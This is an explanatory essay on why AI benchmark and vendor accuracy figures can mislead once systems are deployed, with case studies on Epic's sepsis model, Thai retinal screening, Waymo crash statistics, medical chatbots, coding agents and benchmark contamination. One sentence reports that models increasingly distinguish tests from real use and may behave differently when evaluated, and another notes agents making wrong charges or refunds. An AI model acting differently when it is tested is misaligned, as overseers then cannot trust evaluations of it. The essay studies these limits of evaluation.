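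When a language model doesn't signal its uncertainty, people tend to trust it too much. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people who read a model's ordinary explanations overestimated how often it was right. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to match the model's internal confidence brought readers' estimates closer to its actual accuracy.

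## Why accuracy changes when data and working conditions change

The vendor's 92%, and any confidence figures on its flags, come from 500 files that the vendor chose. The benefits office has different applicants, older scanners and its own criteria for an incomplete file. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a developer used to build or test a system and the data the system processes in use. It can raise or lower a system's scores even when the software hasn't changed. Each kind of shift changes some measures but not others, so a buyer who knows what differs at the new site can often work out which of the vendor's figures still apply.

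### A sepsis model outside its developer's tests

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays.

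In one study, the Epic Sepsis Model had an AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks cases, of 0.63. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, and guessing would give 0.5. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic disputed the study.

Part of the gap came from Epic's definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes alone. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but he considers that definition imprecise and not what matters to patients.

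Another possible cause is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the order can raise the score too late for a warning to help. A developer's test that counts those late scores makes the model look better than it is at the bedside.

### What can change, and which measures move

Let *x* stand for a system's inputs and *y* for the true answer. A test set is a sample from their joint distribution, which factors in two ways:

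P(*x*, *y*) = P(*y*) × P(*x* | *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*)

The simplest shift is a change in prevalence, P(*y*), while each class of case looks the same as before. Recall and the false positive rate stay put because each describes only one class. AUROC stays put too. Precision moves, as it did at the office, where it fell from 92% to 38%. So does narrow accuracy, unless the system happens to be equally good on both classes, as the vendor's is. Confidence figures also go wrong, but by a factor the developer can calculate. With old prevalence *π* and new prevalence *π′*:

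new odds = old odds × [*π′* / (1 − *π′*)] / [*π* / (1 − *π*)]

When the share of incomplete files falls from 50% to 5%, the odds that a flagged file is incomplete are divided by 19. A flag that had a 90% chance of being correct in the vendor's test (odds of 9 to 1) has only a 32% chance at the office. The developer can correct for this without retraining if only the prevalence has changed.

Accuracy often changes because the mix of cases changes. Suppose the system catches 98% of incomplete files that are typed and 68% of those that are handwritten. If a fifth of the incomplete files are handwritten, its recall is 92%. At an office where half are handwritten, its recall is 83%. AUROC also changes. The system's confidence figures stay calibrated if they were calibrated for typed and handwritten files separately. An average calibration error across all files can't establish that.

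For *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 patient visits in a Massachusetts hospital group, without showing staff the scores. Under a definition of sepsis designed for public health surveillance, the model's AUROC was 0.85 overall, but only 0.69 for patients who entered hospital through the emergency department, 0.67 for direct admissions and 0.60 for people who came in for an operation. Those three groups contained 3,874 of the 3,881 sepsis cases.

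The overall figure is so much higher because 68% of the visits were by people the emergency department sent home. Hardly any of them had sepsis, and they were easy to tell apart from the very ill. A hospital that plans to use the model only on its wards should expect a result closer to the lower figures.

Higher prevalence can't lower AUROC by itself, but this rule is easy to misapply because prevalence and case mix often change together. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a comparison of nine hospitals, with more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggest this is because sepsis is hard to distinguish from the other problems of very sick patients, and hospitals with a lot of sepsis also have a lot of those patients.

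The link between inputs and outcome, P(*y* | *x*), can change too. If the benefits office starts accepting a bank statement in place of a payslip, some files that used to count as incomplete now count as complete, though their contents are the same. Any performance measure can change as a result, and the developer can't estimate by how much by reweighting old test results. The developer needs newly labelled files and probably has to retrain the system.

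A different labelling rule changes the score without changing a single output. Dutta and colleagues compared the same scores with three definitions of sepsis:

| Definition | Main use | Cases found | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The hospital group had trained the model on the Sepsis-3 definition, but the model ranked patients best under SEP-1. It scored higher under Sepsis-3 on a measure that summarizes precision and recall, partly because SEP-1 counts so few cases. A vendor can therefore make a model look more accurate by choosing a favorable definition, measure or both.

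Different equipment produces different inputs for the same case, as when an old scanner blurs a signature. Work routines determine which cases reach the system and whether its flags arrive in time to be useful.

| What changes | Recall, false positive rate, AUROC | Precision | Confidence figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence only | Unchanged | Moves | Off by a calculable factor |
| Mix of cases | Can move | Can move | Hold if right for each kind of case |
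| Link between inputs and outcome | Can move | Can move | Usually go wrong |
| Equipment | Can move, along with the share of cases the system can read | Can move | Can go wrong |
| Labelling rule | Measured values move, outputs don't | Same | Same |
| Work routines | May hold for cases the system processes, but recall over all cases can fall | Depends on which cases arrive | Depends on which cases arrive |

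### What Epic changed

Epic released the second version in 2022. It replaced a fixed-coefficient regression with an ensemble of decision trees that each hospital group can train on its own records, and it used the Sepsis-3 definition. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, measured its performance on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, right after each began using it. Epic's own AUROC figures, which the researchers got in a video call, were 0.83 to 0.86. The software is used in 731 hospitals, and a video call is a poor way to publish claims about its performance.

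The claim held up, though. The four AUROCs ran from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. To compare alerts, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
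| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded, with no usable score | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Share of all sepsis cases caught (calculated) | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but its alerts were correct less often than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. At Oregon's sepsis rate, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would have been correct. Michigan's low precision would rise to only about 19% at Oregon's sepsis rate, because the model raised more false alarms among Michigan's patients without sepsis.

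The thresholds differ so much that copying another hospital's would be a serious mistake. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would miss many patients whom a threshold of 14 catches.

The excluded cases result from a work routine. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the score in the first hour unless a blood count has come back, and hospitals differ in how fast they run that test. At Michigan, 30.1% of sepsis patients met the criteria before a usable score was available. Software could hardly have given much warning for people who were already that ill on arrival, so excluding them is a fair way to judge the model. But a hospital that wants to know what share of its sepsis cases the tool will catch needs the 42% figure, which includes these patients, rather than the 60% figure.

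Accuracy measured per patient also differs from accuracy measured per alert. The model recalculates every 15 minutes, and if an alert counts as correct only when sepsis follows within 12 hours, staff must check or silence 21 to 35 alerts to find one true case. The alerts therefore still create a lot of work for nurses, even though the model has become better at ranking patients.

The study has two weaknesses that could make the model look more accurate than it is. All four health systems had tuned it on their own records, so the study didn't measure how it performs untuned. The alerts were also live, and a doctor who sees one may order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, so an alert can help make its own prediction come true. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind less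 likely. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if nobody catches it early. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes but only about 200 retina specialists, so nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist. Google had an algorithm that could grade such pictures immediately. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested such an algorithm on 25,326 images from the national screening programme. All the images were gradable, so the test could not measure how the algorithm would perform on bad photographs.

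Bad photographs were common. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used the system. Lighting was often poor, and the system did not grade about a fifth of the images. Slow internet connections delayed uploads and kept patients waiting. An accuracy score on graded images would not reveal either problem, because neither makes a grade wrong.

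It is sensible for a system to refuse to grade a poor image, but the effect depends on what the clinic does next. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the system catches 95% of cases in readable images, and a fifth of the images are unreadable, equally often for sick and healthy patients. Recall on graded images is 95% whatever the clinic does, but the programme catches 76 of the 100 cases if patients with unreadable images go home, and 96 if the clinic refers them all to a specialist. Referring them all also sends 180 healthy people on a possibly long journey.

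Beede and colleagues found that some nurses were better than others at assessing the photographs, so an immediate grade from the system was useful even in clinics where the system was awkward to use.

A second study from the same programme, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, found high accuracy in use. It followed 7,651 eligible patients between December 2018 and March 2020. Patients got results on the spot, and regional retina specialists checked every image as a safeguard. The system was 94.7% accurate in detecting disease that threatens sight. Screening led to referrals for 31.5% of patients, including those with ungradable images or poor eyesight. These results are compatible with what the nurses reported, because the algorithm could grade images well even though the clinics had trouble getting a grade for every patient.

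### Waymo's crash figures and the freeway ban

Waymo runs driverless taxis in US cities. According to Waymo, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. This measures performance in actual use, and few AI products have a comparable measure.

The calculation counts crashes that hurt anyone inside or outside the car, regardless of who was at fault. The human figure comes from police reports and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same counties. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since denser districts have more crashes. It also raises the human figure because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo makes no such adjustment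 for crashes in which an airbag inflates, and the reduction there is again 82%, so the finding doesn't depend on a high estimate of unreported crashes.

| Area | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
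| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The human rate varies far more between cities than Waymo's does. Waymo drove 59% of its miles in Phoenix and Los Angeles. If it had driven only there, the headline reduction would have been about 68% instead of 82%, even with no change in how the cars drive. The 82% therefore depends partly on where Waymo operates, just as the sepsis model's 0.85 depended partly on who visits an emergency department.

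In November 2026 Waymo's cars made errors in conditions that the figure does not cover. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of them drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California, on 5 November. In a separate incident, one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. It had already paused them once that year, after similar incidents in May, and had gradually resumed them from late July. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the regulator cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite corrective actions. Waymo replied that nobody was hurt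 and no cars collided.

Both the crash figures and the ban can be justified. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because its cars had driven too few freeway miles to include freeways. It also counts only crashes, so a car that drives into a closed work zone and leaves without hitting anyone adds nothing to the injury rate, even though a regulator has good reason to think luck played a part. Someone who read the 82% figure as a general measure of Waymo's driving would have had no warning of either gap, although Waymo openly states the road type.

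#### What the comparison with human drivers can show

An outside analysis by IIHS, a US road-safety research institute, supports the main finding. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Its researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that no ordinary driver would report to the police, which left 64 driverless Waymo crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure. The rate for all reportable crashes was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes.

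A city can use these comparisons to estimate how injuries would change if Waymo's cars replaced average driving on the same streets. They don't establish that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver, because the human average includes drunk, tired and distracted people. Waymo says it lacks the mileage data to work out a crash rate for unimpaired drivers alone. Insurance claims do allow a comparison with people in newer, safer cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars. Newer vehicles therefore explain little of Waymo's advantage.

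The comparison also doesn't adjust for time of day, though crash rates are higher late at night, and the cities it covers get little or no snow. Waymo doesn't yet report fatal crashes separately, because it hasn't driven enough miles for a meaningful test.

Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so part of its record comes from versions no longer in use. More miles alone won't solve this problem. Waymo answers that recent miles make up a growing share of the total, and that splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes to analyse. Both points are fair, and over a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026, so the total is reasonably current. But a fault in the latest release could still go unnoticed in a pooled rate for months.

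Nobody can make the same comparison for Waymo's competitors, because they don't publish their driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the types of crashes that driverless and human-driven cars have. This method can show, for instance, whether intersection crashes make up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes, but not whether driverless cars crash more or less often than human-driven ones.

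### Whether the reported failures are typical

These cases may be a selected sample. A widely used model that fails attracts attention, while one that works as advertised may never be written up, so a reader of the literature would expect accuracy to fall sharply in every new setting.

The record of Epic's first model partly supports the objection. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside validations of the model scored between 0.47 and 0.83. The widely cited 0.63 is near the middle, but the worst result was below chance and the best matched the top of Epic's own range, so someone who read only one of these studies could have formed almost any opinion of the model.

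Accuracy has also held in several of the cases above. Epic's second version scored about as well as its developer said, or better, at the four health systems and in Massachusetts. Dutta and colleagues found no decline in Massachusetts over almost six months. The Thai algorithm stayed accurate with live patients. AI support also improved breast cancer screening in a Swedish trial, described in a later section. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes was 80% after 7.1 million miles and 82% after 271.3 million, although it had expanded its service considerably by then.

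Selection can also favor good results. Developers choose which results to release, and hospitals that validate a model tend to be those with the staff to tune it. According to Wong and colleagues, health systems commonly install sepsis tools without validating them, and failures at those hospitals can't be published because nobody measures them. Studies are least open to either bias when they pick several sites first and then report every one, as the four-system and nine-hospital comparisons did. The main finding of those comparisons is that results differed between sites.

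Most systems have little outside evidence to select from. *Artificial Intelligence in Eye Disease*, a systematic review of research published between January 2015 and August 2026, includes 270 studies, 82 of them on diabetic eye disease. The reviewers confirmed validation on outside data in 130 studies (48%). In 95 (35%), that validation involved a different clinical setting or location, or prospective or real-world use. Only 49 (18%) compared the system directly with clinicians. The studies differed too much to pool their results, so the review gives no average loss of accuracy that a clinic could subtract from a vendor's figure.

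## Why test scores can mislead about assistants and agents

Distribution shift can affect any AI system, but test scores for agents and assistants, which answer people in conversation, can mislead for other reasons too. People can ask them almost anything, in any words, so a test covers only a small part of their use. The score also depends on who types the question, how the grader defines success and what software surrounds the model. The benefits office would face these problems if it replaced its file checker with a chatbot that tells applicants which papers to send.

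### Medical chatbots used by the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who didn't know those answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. Participants read a scenario as if the symptoms were their own, chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health site.

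| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

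The control group named relevant conditions more often than the people with chatbots did. Its odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have. All the groups were about equally bad at judging the level of care needed. They were right 43% of the time overall, compared with 20% for guessing.

Some information never reached the models. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of what the model needed, though in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. But more information was lost after the model answered. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, yet only about a third of participants named one in the end. Of the conditions the models suggested, 34% were right, compared with 39% of the conditions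 participants then listed, so participants did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

Participants' wording also affected the advice they received. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, quotes messages from two participants given the same scenario. One described "a terrible headache" with a stiff neck and pain from light, and GPT-4o suggested a migraine and rest in a dark room. The other wrote of "the worst headache ever", which "came on suddenly", and GPT-4o told them to go to the emergency room. The researchers call the two messages very similar, but the second gave GPT-4o more information, because sudden onset is a classic warning sign of bleeding around the brain. A doctor would have asked the first participant how the headache began.

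Neither exam questions nor simulated patients would have predicted these results. The researchers tested the models on 236 medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions, taken from the MedQA benchmark. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. The researchers also reran the trial with GPT-4o playing the patient. These simulated patients chose the right level of care 57% of the time and named a relevant condition 61% of the time. They were also far more uniform than people. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. Their performance on a scenario only weakly predicted how well people chose the level of care, and did not predict how well people identified conditions.

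Nobody in the trial was ill, and people may describe their own symptoms differently. The scoring may also have exaggerated the gap between models working alone and people using them. An answer counted as right if any condition it named was on the doctors' list, so a model that named five had more chances than a participant who named one or two. But the scoring can't explain why people with a search engine did better than people with a chatbot.

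#### Whether newer models do better

The trial ran from August to October 2024, so all three models are now old. OpenAI told the New York Times that it had phased out the model in the study and that many newer models made far fewer of the common types of mistake on its internal tests. It also said that current ChatGPT models were about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Those questions should help when users leave out symptoms, but not when users have to choose among the model's suggestions. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether users would benefit.

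Tests suggest that newer models still answer too early. *CARE-Bench* (2026) covers 11 models, including GPT-5.5, and contains cases where the right response is to ask for more information. Even with extra prompting, the models recognised only about a third of those cases, and they often gave non-urgent advice instead. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a study at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, of models including GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Grok 4. The models named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had complete data. But every model failed more than 80% of the time when asked for a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions a doctor considers at the start. Arya Rao, the study's lead author, said that the models struggle at the start of a case, when they have little information.

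Results with real patients are more encouraging. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors monitored every conversation. No conversation triggered the study's safety rules for stopping it, but the doctors corrected the chatbot or added information in up to six. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, apparently about the same study, says the chatbot's suggestions matched the confirmed diagnosis in more than half of cases. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the patients would have done as well with a search engine.

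*Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a randomised trial of more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China, in which some patients could consult a chatbot beforehand. The chatbot's advice leaned away from medication and towards diagnostic tests, and the decisions made during the visits shifted the same way. An accuracy score wouldn't reveal this tendency, because each piece of advice might be defensible by itself.

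People with some training can gain a great deal from a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial of 68 medical students, those with a language model chose the right main diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85% of the students with a model were right and none of the others were. This doesn't contradict the British trial, because medical students know which symptoms matter and can judge a model's suggestions. None of these newer studies repeats the British comparison, so we don't yet know how much current models would help the public with the same scenarios.

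### Code that passes its tests

Benchmarks for coding agents usually grade the work with automated tests. SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely cited, gives agents real problems from open-source projects and checks whether their changes pass the associated tests. The maintainers of such a project, who decide what code to accept, look for more than passing tests.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, has twice compared whether an agent's code passes tests with whether it is ready to use. METR's *Research Update* (2025) covers 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' own tests on 38% of them (±19 points). METR then reviewed the code for missing tests, missing or incorrect documentation, formatting faults and other problems, such as brittle or hard-to-read code. A submission counted as ready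 to use only if it had none of these problems, and working code often failed the review.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a larger comparison, with agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four developers who maintain scikit-learn, Sphinx or pytest, three widely used software projects, reviewed 296 AI-written contributions. About half of those that passed the automated tests would not have been accepted, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in maintainers' decisions. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* puts the rejected share at between half and two-thirds, depending on the model.

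That range is wide enough to reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose one agent's code passes the tests on 60% of tasks and maintainers reject half of that passing code, while another's passes on 66% and maintainers reject two-thirds of it. The second agent scores higher on the benchmark but produces acceptable code for only 22% of tasks, compared with 30% for the first.

How much this matters depends on the job. Automated tests are a reasonable measure for someone who needs a script once and cares mainly that it works. A team that has to maintain the code for ten years also needs it to be readable and documented. METR doesn't regard its result as a fundamental limit on what the agents can do, because the agents got no feedback and no second attempt, which a human developer would normally get. An agent could probably also fix many of the faults, such as formatting, if someone pointed them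 out.

Benchmarks can understate progress as well. The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the improvement in AI coding between April and December 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex, the software that Anthropic and OpenAI built around their models. METR's benchmark doesn't test models inside those products. The post is more opinion than measurement, but it fits Hardy and colleagues' finding that an agent's results depend heavily on its scaffold.

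### Leaked questions and misnamed tests

A benchmark is *contaminated* if its questions or answers are in a model's training data. The model can then recall an answer instead of working it out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as a reason to stop using a benchmark that OpenAI published in August 2024.

The effect on a score is easy to estimate in a simple case. Let *a* be the model's accuracy on questions it hasn't seen and *z* the share of questions that have leaked, and assume that it gets every leaked question right:

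measured score = *a*(1 − *z*) + *z*

If a model's true accuracy *a* is 60% and the share of leaked questions *z* is 20%, the model scores 68%. It would outrank a model that is 65% accurate and has seen none of the questions. On a 500-question test, the usual 95% interval around 68% runs from 64% to 72%, which excludes the true 60%. Adding more questions wouldn't help if the same share of them had leaked.

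Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, combine leaks with a second problem, that questions become too easy. In their model, the power of a question to separate good systems from better ones is:

*d* = *φ*(*θ* − *c*) × (1 − *z*)

Here *θ* is the question's difficulty, *c* is the ability of the best current models, and *z* now measures how exposed that single question is. The function *φ* is highest when difficulty and ability match. A question that all the leading models answer correctly, or all fail, does not distinguish between them. As models improve, the useful questions are increasingly hard ones, which few people have the expertise to write. Esposito and Zhang therefore recommend keeping questions secret while they are in use, but publishing the procedures for writing and scoring them. Their model gives the direction of these effects but not their size for any real benchmark.

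A secret, difficult test can still measure the wrong thing. *Construct validity* is the extent to which a test measures what its name suggests or its users assume. MedQA measures the kind of knowledge that licensing exams require, and the British trial shows how little that can reveal about advising the public. The tests in coding benchmarks can be too lenient about quality and also too strict about method. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers wrote many of these tests to check one particular change, so they may reject a correct solution that uses a different method. OpenAI adds that better models have made such flaws easier to find.

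According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. Their behaviour in a test may therefore not match their behaviour in use.

### Agents that succeed only some of the time

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University put 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs of each task. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a submission from Princeton researchers to NIST, summarises the study. It used twelve measures, which fall into four groups:

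- *consistency*: whether the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task under the same conditions
- *robustness*: whether it copes with rephrased instructions, changed data formats and technical faults
- *predictability*: whether its confidence separates the tasks it will complete from those it won't
- *safety*: whether it breaks set rules, and how much harm results when it does.

An ordinary accuracy score doesn't show whether an agent fails the same tasks every time. Suppose two agents each average 70% on 100 tasks. Agent A always completes the same 70 and fails the other 30, while Agent B has a 70% chance of completing any task on each attempt.

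| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 70% | 70% |
| Tasks completed in all five runs | 70% | 17% |
| Tasks completed at least once in five runs | 70% | 99.8% |

Staff can learn which tasks to keep away from agent A, whereas agent B may fail on something it did correctly yesterday. The Princeton researchers prefer A's kind of failure for that reason. But as the last row shows, if the user has an easy and reliable way to check results, agent B can try again until it succeeds, and is then far more useful than agent A. This exception doesn't apply when an attempt has irreversible effects, such as sending a payment.

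Among the models in the study, released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily over time, but an overall score for consistency, robustness and predictability improved only marginally. Agents often handled technical faults such as timeouts well, but could fail when a request was reworded without changing its meaning. Most couldn't predict which tasks they would get right.

Some of that apparent overconfidence came from errors in the answer key of τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. An agent that was sure of a correct answer could look overconfident because the key was wrong. When the researchers used only tasks they had verified, predictability scores improved for almost every agent. They also searched the full records of the agents' work for rule violations. The most common was a wrong charge or refund, which would not be visible in the final score.

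The researchers call the findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks, and the study doesn't cover models from 2026. They also point out that an agent needs more reliability in some roles than in others. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be a good helper for a caseworker who reads its drafts but unfit to send letters unsupervised.

### Which interface, and which month

The answers may also depend on how and when the tester accesses the model. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026) reports a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, ahead of the US midterm elections. In October, 14% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If all seven answered the same number of questions,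 the other four averaged about 7%, so the overall 14% is a poor guide to any one chatbot.

Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. Programmers use this interface to build Claude into their own products, often without the instructions and tools that Anthropic adds to its consumer app. The nonprofit answered that it got comparable results on the web interface. If so, inactive safeguards explain little of Claude's error rate, and voters, who mostly use the web version, would see a similar rate. The error rate on the developer interface still matters to anyone building a voter information service on Claude. Testers can avoid this dispute by reporting an error rate for each interface.

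Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers, so Copilot's October figure may already have been out of date when NPR published it. The correct answers can also change, for instance when an official extends a deadline, so a chatbot that was right in September may be wrong in October even if its software hasn't changed.

### A collection of 28 failures

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, argue that such gaps between scores and usefulness are systematic. They list 28 cases: nine from education, six from software engineering, nine from healthcare and four from law. They name three kinds of failure:

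- *Proxy displacement*: an easily measured quantity takes the place of the one that matters. A US health algorithm predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their needs. At the same risk score, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients.
- *Temporal collapse*: evaluators mistake a short-term or assisted result for a lasting one. Mental health chatbots have reduced symptoms over two or three weeks, but evidence of longer benefit is weak and mixed.
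- *Distributional concealment*: a good average hides failures for some people or places. Software that detected Covid-19 on chest X-rays had learned to recognise features such as the scanner and the patient's position, and did badly on images from elsewhere.

Mondal and Bhardwaj want evaluators to measure *utility*, the change in what a person can do because of the system:

utility = capability after using the system − capability before

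An evaluator can also take "before" to mean how well people do without the system at the same point in time. In the British medical trial, which used this comparison, all three chatbots had negative utility for naming relevant conditions, meaning that people did worse with them than without them.

The definition is useful, but the 28 cases can't show how common the problem is. Mondal and Bhardwaj don't explain how they chose them, and they describe every one as a system that scored well on a benchmark and then fell short. Anyone looking for such cases could find 28 whether 5% or 95% of high-scoring systems fall short.

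The cases are also uneven. The title refers to generative AI, but several cases concern older, non-generative systems, such as Epic's sepsis model and hospital heart monitors. Some describe a worry instead of a failure, for example that AI summaries "plausibly" weaken memory because students no longer have to recall the material. The table describes the outside results for Epic's model as "high or reasonable", although Wong, Otles and colleagues had found an AUROC of 0.63. The number of cases is given as 24, 25 and 28 in different parts of the paper, and eight of the 28 aren't assigned to any of the three failures.

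Other entries are well supported and concern recent products. A legal research tool from Westlaw gave false or unsupported answers to 33% of queries, and about 40% of the code that GitHub's Copilot assistant wrote in one study contained a known type of security flaw. Mondal and Bhardwaj consider benchmarks valuable for tracking progress when little is at stake. They hold that a good score is necessary but not sufficient evidence of usefulness, and the cases are enough to support the claim that it is not sufficient.

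### Results from real work are rising too

On the other side of the argument, models have become much more useful at actual work while their scores have risen. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to AI agents. In October, the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. The researchers don't pay for this themselves, but they probably wouldn't use so much if it wasted their time.

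These figures avoid several of the problems above because the tasks are real work that someone wanted done. But researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and that selection can bias the success rate. Success was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A team that hands over equal numbers of these two kinds of task would have an overall success rate of 52%. If it learns from experience to hand over four monitoring tasks for every coding task, the rate rises to 68% with no improvement in the agents. Selection could also lower the rate, because people who trust an agent more tend to give it harder work. It would take a big shift in the mix of tasks to account for all of a doubling in seven months.

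None of this shows how well benchmark gains predict gains in use. Both have risen, but any two things that rise over the same months will appear related. A better test would record each new model's benchmark score and its success on a fixed sample of the real job, then check whether larger gains on one go with larger gains on the other. None of the studies described here does that over several generations of models, so we have to rely on less direct evidence.

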